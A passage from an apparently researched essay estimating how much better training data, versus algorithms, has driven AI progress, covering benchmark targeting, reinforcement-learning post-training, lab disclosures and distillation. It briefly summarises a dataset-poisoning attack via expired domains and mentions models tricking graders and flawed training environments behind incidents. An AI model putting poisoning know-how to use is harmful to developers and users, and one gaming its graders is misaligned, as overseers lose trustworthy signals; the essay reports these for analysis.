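| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | About 81% |

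The practice material may have suited these tests less well. Most of the practice questions had four answer choices, while those in MMLU-Pro have ten. When the team cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four choices, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. That 1.6-point lead could reflect broader ability, or practice that the older models still lacked.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the idea to models that other teams had trained to reason about mathematics. They gave each model a short round of reinforcement learning, first on one solved problem and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this training, the reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by an average of 27 points. Afterwards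 the lead almost vanished, except in models distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which seem to have learned something from its examples that this training alone couldn't teach.

### A Flynn effect for models

Average IQ scores rose for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. One explanation is that people became more used to the kind of thinking the tests require. Millidge thinks language models have had a strong Flynn effect of their own. He compares a child who has wandered in from the jungle with one whose parents have prepared them for an exam since birth. The prepared child scores far higher even if both have the same aptitude and neither has seen the questions.

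In this comparison, Qwen3 is better prepared for benchmarks than Llama 2 because its training data includes synthetic practice material. Millidge expects Llama 2 to do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

Few users want to know about those forum posts either, but many want help with code and mathematics. If better-targeted data makes a model better at these, the progress is real. Millidge largely agrees, since he defines high-quality data as data that matches the tasks people care about. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also accept this kind of training. They compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Mexico City Olympics, which the organisers didn't ban and athletes came to regard as an excellent way to train. They do object to comparing models that have had different amounts of targeted training.

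This defence works only if the gains carry over from the test to real work. Writing a working program is close to what a programmer does, but few jobs resemble choosing between four lettered answers. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Apple researchers measured how well gains carry over to other tests. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, changing only how they selected the web pages.

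| How the team selected pages | Score on ten standard benchmarks | Score on 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with DCLM-Baseline's filter, targeting the ten standard benchmarks raised scores on those tests by 1.7 points but lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points. Leakage doesn't explain the gain, because the team selected pages using the benchmarks' training questions and removed text that overlapped with the test questions. Targeting the wider set of 39 caused no such loss. The trade-off therefore seems to come from targeting a narrow set of tests, and a developer who targets many kinds of task may avoid most of it.

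Anson Ho writes in the Epoch AI newsletter that benchmark targeting should make us slightly more sceptical of rapid progress, "but not by that much", because models do generalise to some extent. He doesn't have a more precise estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, lowered an estimate of algorithmic progress partly because of benchmark targeting.

The equal-practice results show how much the estimated efficiency gain could depend on the size of the correction. Suppose benchmarks imply a gain of 10× a year, and the logarithm of this gain shrinks in proportion to the newer models' lead. If 81% of the lead remains after equal practice, as on MMLU-Pro, the gain is about 6.5× a year. If 67% remains, as on MATH Level 5, it is 4.7×. But on MMLU and GSM8K, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that equal practice cut the measured progress since November 2023 to a sixth, which would leave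 a gain of only about 1.5× a year.

Ho's small correction fits the harder benchmarks much better than the easier ones. It may be too small for Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which relies on MMLU. With the same training on multiple-choice questions, GPT-3 might have scored well above 44%.

### How the choice of abilities changes data's share

Practice with lettered answers probably explains little of the 12× gain from data in Patel and Han's experiment. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at around 10²² FLOP, or at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP if they had some practice first. Patel and Han's largest models used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is probably too little for practice to help. Subject matter could still have contributed to the gain, because filters that favour educational pages also favour the topics that many benchmarks cover.

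Data's share of the gain can depend heavily on the benchmark. Apple's data multipliers are 10.4× for school science and 1.8× for understanding pronouns. If better recipes contribute a further 3.7× to both, as in Patel and Han, data accounts for 64% of the combined gain in school science on a log scale, but only 31% in understanding pronouns.

An estimate of progress in programming should count the full benefit of better code data, as long as that benefit carries over to unfamiliar programming tasks. An estimate of progress in general ability should include tasks that developers haven't targeted, and better data would probably account for a smaller share of that progress.

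## Expert data and reinforcement learning after pretraining

Since 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from training done after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The contributions of data and algorithms are hardest to separate at this stage because the model generates most of the text it learns from.

### How the training works

Details vary, but a common version has five steps:

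1. The developer chooses a problem with a checkable answer, such as an equation to solve or a program that has to pass certain tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, say eight, including its reasoning.
3. A grader scores each attempt, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If two of the eight succeeded, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
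5. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the above-average attempts more likely and those in the others less likely.

If all eight attempts fail, each one equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success and one failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.01. So a set of problems that works well for training one model can be nearly useless for a weaker one. Developers often first train the model on worked solutions from experts or a stronger model, so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

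| Part | Example | Data or algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A faulty program to repair | Data |
| Expert solutions | A chemist's worked answer | Data |
| Graders | An answer key, or a doctor's marking guide | Data, though some graders are themselves trained models |
| Environments | A simulated office computer with files and email | Data, though programmers build them as software |
| Rules for choosing tasks | Skipping problems the model always solves | Either |
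| The model's own attempts | Eight tries at one equation | Either |
| Update rule | How far to shift the probabilities | Algorithm |

In reinforcement learning, the model produces new training text by attempting tasks. A better algorithm or more compute also improves these attempts, so the rest of this section counts as data only the tasks, solutions, graders and environments that developers supply.

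### A tenfold gain from early reasoning models

Byrnes left reinforcement learning out of his efficiency estimates because it changes what models can do. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg nevertheless estimated a compute multiplier for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was probably a further-trained GPT-4o. They fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. According to the curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to GPT-4o's compute.

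Estimates for other tests and models, including Anthropic's Claude, mostly fell between 1× and 100×, with 10× as a central figure. Some of this gain comes from thinking for longer before answering. To separate that from the effect of training, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally, so each would account for a factor of about 3.2 in a 10× gain. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as much text as the older one, so the share attributed to training includes some gain from writing more.

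The curve may also understate the gain. It treats all the improvement among earlier GPT models as the result of more compute, though some came from better algorithms and data. This overestimates the benefit of extra compute, so the curve gives too low a figure for the compute needed to match o1.

The gain also depends on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning models had little advantage in creative writing or in guessing a photograph's location, but a large one in competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

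### The same pretraining loss, different abilities

Two disclosures from late 2026 allow a comparison without a fitted curve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The losses and Anthropic's scores below are from that reply, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The last column is from Epoch AI's public index, which combines many benchmarks in a similar way.

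| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.022 a year in this period. The difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 is therefore equal to about a month of pretraining progress. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 17 to 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. Before April 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 8 points a year, so o3's lead there is equal to more than two years of progress at that pace. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either model but still scored well below o3.

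Two models with equal losses may have started from different pretraining. Ho and Berg thought o3 might have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. OpenAI also measured the losses on its own code, so models that match there could differ in other subjects. o3 also generates much longer reasoning than GPT-4o before answering, so the 22 points are the combined effect of new tasks, new algorithms and more computation per answer.

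Progress also sped up across the industry. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year before an estimated break in April 2024, and by about 15 points a year after it. OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until that September, so either the date is imprecise or something besides reasoning models contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found acceleration in three. Separate trend lines for ordinary and reasoning models fit those three best, and the line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

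The blogger nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that the 2024 break occurred only in OpenAI's models. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models similarly doubled in late 2025, possibly because Anthropic made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, that would strengthen the case that this kind of training caused the acceleration, but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic had been waiting for better algorithms or for enough good tasks.

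Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how much models improve without a lower pretraining loss. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) predicts the scores of 19 reasoning models on Epoch AI's index from their release dates and the losses of their base models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, so slightly more than half of the progress came without any improvement in loss. Post-training is the obvious explanation, but pretraining data could have contributed too, since text chosen to suit the benchmarks can raise scores without lowering the loss on ordinary text. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

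### A thousand worked examples

The most striking evidence that data matters in post-training comes from very small datasets. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. They selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate the solutions. They used no reinforcement learning and kept the training method the same for every dataset.

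| Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 selected | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The selected thousand did about as well as the full set. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gap between 50.0% and 53.3% is one question, and the selected thousand beat the random thousand by only four questions. On MATH500, a larger set of competition problems, training on random examples produced most of the improvement. Selection helped, but training on any long worked solutions mattered a great deal.

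Training on the selected examples took 7 GPU-hours, compared with 394 for the full set, a saving of 56×. It would be a mistake to set this beside the 12× that Patel and Han found for pretraining data. Pretraining a model of this size on Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and even the longer of the two runs added only about 0.02% to that. If a stage uses a share s of all training compute, and better data makes that stage m times more efficient, the multiplier for the whole model is

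1 / (1 − s + s/m)

The best value of s for a frontier model is unknown outside the labs. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that post-training should take between 20% and 90% of the compute. A 56× saving in post-training compute would reduce total compute by a factor of 1.2 at the low end and 8.6 at the high end, if it held in runs that large, which nobody has shown.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *LIMO* with 817 examples, which brought the same Qwen model to 57% on AIME 2024. They suggested that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and that the examples only showed it how to use what it knew. To test this, they used the same examples to train an older Qwen model of the same size, which had seen far less mathematics in pretraining. It reached only about 10%. On this view, much of LIMO's result is due to data, but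 more to the pretraining data than to the 817 examples.

There is a further complication, since stronger models wrote most of the solutions in both projects. Some of the gain is therefore distillation.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

The same objection applies to reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes other training methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The models with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given hundreds. Reinforcement learning seemed to make good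 solutions more frequent without adding many that the base model couldn't already produce.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the grader while keeping the tasks and the algorithm the same. Correct grading raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 29 points, and random grading raised it by 21. Random grading gives no information about mathematics, so most of that improvement must have come from habits the model already had, such as writing out its reasoning as code. Random grading did little for Llama and OLMo models, which had different pretraining. Researchers who tested only Qwen could easily have credited the new tasks and answer keys with a gain that almost any grader would have produced.

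Longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks may give a model new abilities. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model could solve some kinds of puzzle that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it got. The researchers also changed the algorithm to keep the long run stable, so we can't attribute the new abilities to the tasks alone.

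If neither the tasks nor the algorithm would achieve anything alone, the Shapley value would split Ho and Berg's 3.2× gain from reasoning training equally, into two factors of about 1.8× that multiply together. But a developer couldn't use that split to decide whether to buy more tasks or improve the algorithm next.

### When a better algorithm raises the ceiling

The algorithm can make a large difference even when the tasks stay the same. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to train on mathematics problems. They found that the success rate R on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as the compute C spent on reinforcement learning grows:

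R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Many changes to the algorithm mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. A change that only halves C_mid has a compute multiplier of exactly 2. Other changes raised the ceiling, A. Calculating the model's final layer in higher numerical precision increased A from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained the model on them then computed more similar probabilities for each token. The multiplier is infinite for any success rate between 0.52 and 0.61, because the less precise version never reaches it.

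This resembles switching to a pretraining dataset that contains material the old one lacked. It also means that a developer with poor numerical settings could buy thousands of new tasks, see disappointing results, and then find after fixing the settings that the tasks were good.

Their final recipe, ScaleRL, also stops using problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time. Khatri and colleagues treat this rule as part of the algorithm, but a researcher who removed equally uninformative pages from a pretraining dataset would call it data curation. Classifying the rule as curation would change the share of progress credited to data, even though the training would be the same.

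### What developers pay for

Developers don't publish comparisons of their old and new task collections, so their spending is the main public evidence of how much they value these tasks. TechCrunch (2025), citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. In early 2026, Epoch AI put data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, including on environments, in the billions of dollars. Anthropic now has thousands of environments, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). The company also says that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents involving its models, so the quality of environments affects more than test scores.

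Good post-training data also takes time to design and collect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* lists this among the reasons OpenAI couldn't quickly scale up post-training. OpenAI was under so much competitive pressure that it would presumably have spent the money if money alone could have solved the problem.

A company sets its budget by what it expects to gain, before it knows the result. Some environments turn out to be too easy, or to have graders that the model can trick. Repeat purchases are better evidence than spending plans, because a developer can train on a first batch before ordering more. But even a successful purchase may not save much compute. Suppose a developer pays $10 million for accounting tasks that improve its model as much as $2 million of extra training would have. The purchase still makes sense if the better model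 wins $50 million of business before a competitor's does, even though the price is five times the value of the compute saved.

Price can also understate how much data contributes. Most of the text behind Patel and Han's 12× figure came from a free public archive, and filtering it cost far less than hiring doctors and programmers to write new material.

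## What frontier labs disclose and what can be inferred

Frontier labs probably know a good deal about how much their data has contributed, because they have to compare datasets before committing to an expensive training run. They publish very little of what they know, so outsiders have to infer data's contribution from short descriptions of the data, a few published curves and how quickly competitors catch up.

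### What the labs publish about their data

Developers usually release a system card, a report mainly on safety tests, with each new model. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 covers the training data in a few sentences. The data came from the public internet, partner companies, and users, paid trainers and researchers, and OpenAI filtered it for quality and to reduce personal information. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 lists similar sources and adds synthetic data made inside the company. It also gives March 2025 as the cut-off for web text and mentions deduplication and classification.

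OpenAI's description of its training data doesn't help estimate the effect of data. An estimate would need at least the number of tokens, the share from each source, some measure of how strict the filters were, and the same facts about an earlier model, and the card gives none of these. OpenAI described the data for o1 in much the same way a year earlier, and it could have kept the same wording even if the value of every token had doubled since its previous model.

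The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers also changed the questions and added companies. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more and stay in business, but IBM isn't competing to have the most capable model.

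Two laws now require summaries of training data. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, with a standard form for developers to fill in. California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026.

| What an estimate needs | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | One of three broad bands | A general range |
| Share from each source | Main datasets and most-scraped websites, without exact shares | Sources or owners, without shares |
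| Quality filtering | Not required in any detail | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it, and which available models wrote it | Whether the developer used it |
| Old and new data compared at equal compute | Not required | Not required |

The middle band for text on the EU form runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens and Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion, so both would be reported in the same band. Most of the gain that Patel and Han measured wouldn't show up on the form either, because their datasets were mostly different selections from the same public archive. If a developer greatly improved its filtering of Common Crawl, its summaries from before and after the change would look nearly identical.

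Both laws are more informative about distillation. If a developer names the model that wrote its synthetic data, outsiders can at least tell that the usual count omits some of the compute behind the new model. But the laws' main purpose is to help copyright holders and consumers find out what went into a model, and a list of sources can do that without showing how useful each source was.

### Why the labs keep quiet

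OpenAI stopped disclosing model size, training compute and dataset details with GPT-4, citing competition and safety in its March 2023 technical report. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets.

Copyright gives developers another reason not to name their data sources, because doing so can expose them to expensive lawsuits. Meta's paper on the first Llama model, from early 2023, named the datasets it used, including a collection of pirated books called Books3. Writers who sued Meta a few months later quoted that passage. The paper on Llama 2 described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

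Security is another argument for withholding details about training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of a popular image dataset for about $60. The dataset was a public list of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the images. A detailed list of the pages a lab trains on would make similar attacks easier, and a description of its filters would help attackers evade them.

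Copyright and security are good reasons to hide the names of data sources, but much weaker reasons to hide a compute multiplier. A lab could report, for example, that training on its 2026 dataset works as well as training on its 2025 dataset with 1.8 times the compute, without identifying any book or website. Only competition explains why labs don't publish such numbers, since a rival could use them to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on text or on optimizers.

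The silence affects each kind of estimate differently.

| Kind of estimate | What is hidden | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions over past models | Compute and dataset size for many recent frontier models | The formula runs on outsiders' guesses, or leaves those models out |
| Lists of known innovations | Inventions that labs never published | The remainder that might be data looks too large |
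| Retraining experiments | Private datasets and private recipes | The result describes public practice, which may lag on both |
| Reported gains from curation | Experiments that failed | Published multipliers are probably higher than typical ones |
| Comparisons of released models | Token counts and teacher models | Distillation can look like efficient training |

These errors bias estimates in different directions. Unpublished recipes would make data's share look too big in a list of innovations, but private expert-written and synthetic text would make it look too small in a retraining experiment that uses only public web pages.

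### OpenAI's thirteen losses

In November 2026 OpenAI made an exception when Pachocki published the held-out loss of 13 of its base models, as part of a proposal that labs use loss to set shared limits. He acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh that concern.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the sample. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the latest models. This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the latest models more than 45%.

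Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the series for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. METR now puts the ratio at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

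Better data could produce a sudden drop like this. So could more compute, a better recipe, or a change in the measurement.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its loss figures for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, and longer tokens contain more to predict. If the new tokens were 3% longer on this code, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a 3% higher loss. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would then be 0.878 on the old scale, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.03 instead of less than 0.01. The loss trend before 2026 would therefore look less flat.

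A tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain the steep part of the curve. The developer Simon Willison found that seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family, had the same token count in one test. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that they share a tokenizer, but they very likely do. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of held-out code is small.

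### Two years of research at once

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less exciting explanation, pointing out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. METR's line bends at almost exactly that date. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements it had accumulated in the meantime, and then used computing power it had been unable to use earlier.

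gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

A rough calculation makes the idea plausible. At METR's fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.04 in the two years before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after. The total, 0.16 over two and three quarter years, is about 0.06 a year. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within about a year of each other. Averaged over the delay, OpenAI's pretraining has therefore improved no faster than it did at the start of the series.

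Anthropic's data fits this explanation fairly well. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A problem specific to OpenAI would produce this difference. But if Anthropic's loss did start falling faster too, something else must have happened at the same time, such as larger training runs across the industry. The two companies measured loss on different text, so nobody can compare the curves directly to see how much of the change a problem specific to OpenAI would leave unexplained.

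In a METR research note of December 5, described by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich examine why two indexes of AI capability show no matching break in early 2026. They suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on that skill and how much on lower loss. If so, converting 2026 progress into a compute multiplier will give a much larger acceleration when the calculation uses loss than when it uses benchmarks.

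Even if gw is entirely right, we learn only when the improvements happened, not what they were. Two years of postponed research could have been on filtering, synthetic text, optimizers, or all three.

### Why loss alone can't separate the causes

According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. If GPT-5.5 took a tenth of the compute to train, OpenAI's data and recipe together became ten times more efficient between the two models, but if it took the same compute, there was no gain by this measure. We can't tell which is true because OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model. Raschka asks for the plot of these losses to be redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would resolve the question.

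One might hope to work backwards from the loss using a scaling law. For compute-optimal training with the corrected Chinchilla constants, the removable part of the loss, L − E, shrinks in proportion to C^−0.178. A fall from L₁ to L₂ therefore corresponds to an increase in effective compute of

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/0.178)

But nobody outside OpenAI knows E, the loss that would remain on this code even with perfect training. The table shows what a fall in loss from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.80 would mean for three guesses of E.

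| Assumed value of E | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2× |
| 0.5 | 3.5× |
| 0.7 | 24× |

The exponent also comes from models trained on ordinary web text in 2022, and it could easily be different for OpenAI's code. Even if 3.5× were correct, it would be the product of three unknown numbers: the growth in training compute, the multiplier from data and the multiplier from the recipe. OpenAI could have reached 3.5× with 3.5 times as many operations and no new ideas, or with the same compute and a much better dataset.

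The choice of test text is a further complication, because training on similar text lowers the loss. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the dull details that may still bring gains. If OpenAI raised that share, the loss on its own code would probably fall, and a multiplier based on that loss would overstate the gain on everything else.

Labs could settle much of this without revealing any of their data. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a company could calculate its efficiency gains. The company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it calculates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3×. Davidson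 guesses that rumours of gains of 10× a year come from calculations like this one.

Some of that 3.3× may come only from the company also building a bigger model, since some improvements work better at scale. So Davidson suggests a second comparison, in which the company runs the 2026 methods with only the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

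Davidson's "methods" include the dataset, so finding data's share takes one more training run. The company would train its 2025 recipe on its 2026 dataset, again with 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the same recipe would have needed 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to do as well on the 2025 dataset. Data then contributed a 1.8× gain and the new recipe a further 1.4×, so data's share is 64% on a log scale. Running the new recipe on the old dataset as well would show how much the two gains overlap.

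Repeating a frontier training run to measure how much better data contributes would be very expensive, but runs a hundredth of the size would still use about 10,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. Labs may already have many of the results. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and a lab needs scaling curves to make such forecasts. Davidson thinks companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months and urges them to publish the figures. The companies would need to report results on several kinds of text and on benchmarks.

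### What fast followers reveal

Without such figures, some people have tried to infer the importance of data from competition between labs. Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026 that followers catch up quickly because they can distil data from the leaders' public models, but can't copy training tricks that way. If he is right, a lead that disappears within months must have come largely from better data.

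There is good evidence that followers distil. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique when the two governments discussed it in July. How much it helps is more disputed. Reuters reported in November that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to one US official. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody in the report estimated the compute saved, and all three sources have a stake in the dispute or close contacts with those who do.

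Distillation probably can't have replaced ordinary pretraining data, because the quantities involved are too small. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 80 billion, or half a percent of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. But 80 billion tokens is an enormous amount for post-training, where a thousand worked solutions can make a large difference. The accusations therefore support Patel's argument as it applies to post-training, but give little reason to extend it to the web text behind most estimates of algorithmic progress.

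The other half of the argument, that followers can't copy training tricks, is weaker. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and hid its raw reasoning from users, which made that reasoning hard to distil. DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores, four months later. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained its base model with reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. Knowing that the approach worked, and roughly what it involved, seems to have been enough for DeepSeek to reproduce much of the result. DeepSeek then published its method, so other labs didn't have to rediscover it. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs.

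Text distilled from a teacher model reflects the teacher's algorithms as well as its data. If a leading lab invents a better reinforcement learning algorithm and trains a model on the same problems as before, the model will write better solutions. A follower who trains on those solutions gains from the algorithm without learning what it was, and an outsider would attribute the follower's improvement to better data. Followers could therefore catch up quickly even if the leader's advantage came entirely from better algorithms.

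Ivanov found that open-weight models made about half their recent progress without any improvement in loss. This is consistent with followers distilling the leaders' post-training, but also with followers doing their own reinforcement learning. Researchers could distinguish the two by measuring how quickly followers match abilities that a leader has announced but kept out of its public models, since followers can't distil those. If followers match these abilities as quickly as public ones, something other than distillation is closing the gap.

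## Whether data gains can continue

The case that gains will level off is fairly strong for filtering but much weaker for training data as a whole. A developer can switch from raw web pages to well-filtered ones only once. If that switch produced most of the gain so far, further gains will shrink as filters approach the best they can do. But developers also train on material that no filter could have found on the web, such as rewritten pages, problems with checkable answers and records of AI agents at work.

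### Why filtering has a ceiling

Patel and Han point out that nobody is producing another internet's worth of data, and that curation can improve a fixed collection only so much. They didn't test whether synthetic data can make up the difference, so they don't predict that gains will stall.

A simple model shows how the gain fades. Line up every page in a pool from most to least useful, and let x be a page's position, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. Suppose the page at x is worth 10(1 − x)⁹ average pages. The best page is then worth ten average ones, and the page in the middle about a fiftieth of one. A perfect filter that keeps the best share p leaves text with an average value of

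(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰) / p

This is also the compute multiplier. The table applies it to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and a training run of 41 trillion tokens. The pool is the size of DataComp-LM's raw collection, and 41 trillion is roughly the number of tokens today's largest runs would need at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Share kept | Multiplier over unfiltered text | Gain from the latest tightening | Tokens left | Passes needed |
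|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | | 240 trillion | Less than 1 |
| 10% | 6.5× | 6.5× | 24 trillion | 1.7 |
| 1% | 9.6× | 1.5× | 2.4 trillion | 17 |
| 0.1% | 10× | 1.04× | 0.24 trillion | 170 |

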